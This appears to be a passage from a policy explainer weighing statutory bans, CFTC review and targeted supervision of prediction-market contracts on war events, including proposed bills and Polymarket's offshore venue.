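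Better evidence supports the agency's concern about the "fog of war", the shortage of reliable information during fighting. The edit to the Myrnohrad map and the threats against Emanuel Fabian both involved war contracts.

Some members of Congress want to ban certain event contracts by statute instead of leaving the decision to the CFTC. In March 2026 Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Mike Levin introduced the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban registered exchanges from listing contracts on war, terrorism, assassination or an individual's death. Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill, the BETS OFF Act, which would also restrict bets on government actions. A statutory ban would be quicker to apply than the CFTC's 90-day review, and a future CFTC could not relax it.

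Supporters of supervised markets argue that a ban moves trading elsewhere without stopping it. The CFTC accepted part of this argument in June, when it proposed to count the risk of driving traders offshore as a reason against blocking a contract. A registered exchange knows its customers, keeps records and has to answer the regulator's questions. In a comment letter on the proposal, PTG (2026) argued that targeted rules serve the public better than broad bans. It wanted contracts that resist manipulation, settlement based on verifiable data, and surveillance designed for the abuse these markets attract.

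Supporters can also point to hedging, since marine insurance or oil futures may cover only part of a shipping company's loss if a strait closes. That is a good reason to allow contracts on the economic effects of a war, but a much weaker reason to allow bets on which road junction an army will capture by a given date.

Supervision works best when an exchange can check the result. It can confirm a signed ceasefire by asking both governments and waiting for the text. However well it knows its customers, it can do little to establish whether a missile or a piece of debris hit an empty field. A legal US market might also attract more money to contracts on such events and increase the reward for corrupting the source used to settle them. The case for a ban is therefore stronger for contracts on individual strikes and small advances.

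But a ban on registered exchanges would not have prevented the tampering in Myrnohrad or the threats against Fabian, because the contracts in both cases traded on Polymarket's offshore venue. Blocking access to that venue, as France ordered in July, targets it more directly. Americans have gotten around Polymarket's own ban, which suggests that determined traders would get around a block too, although it might keep out many casual traders and reduce the money at stake.
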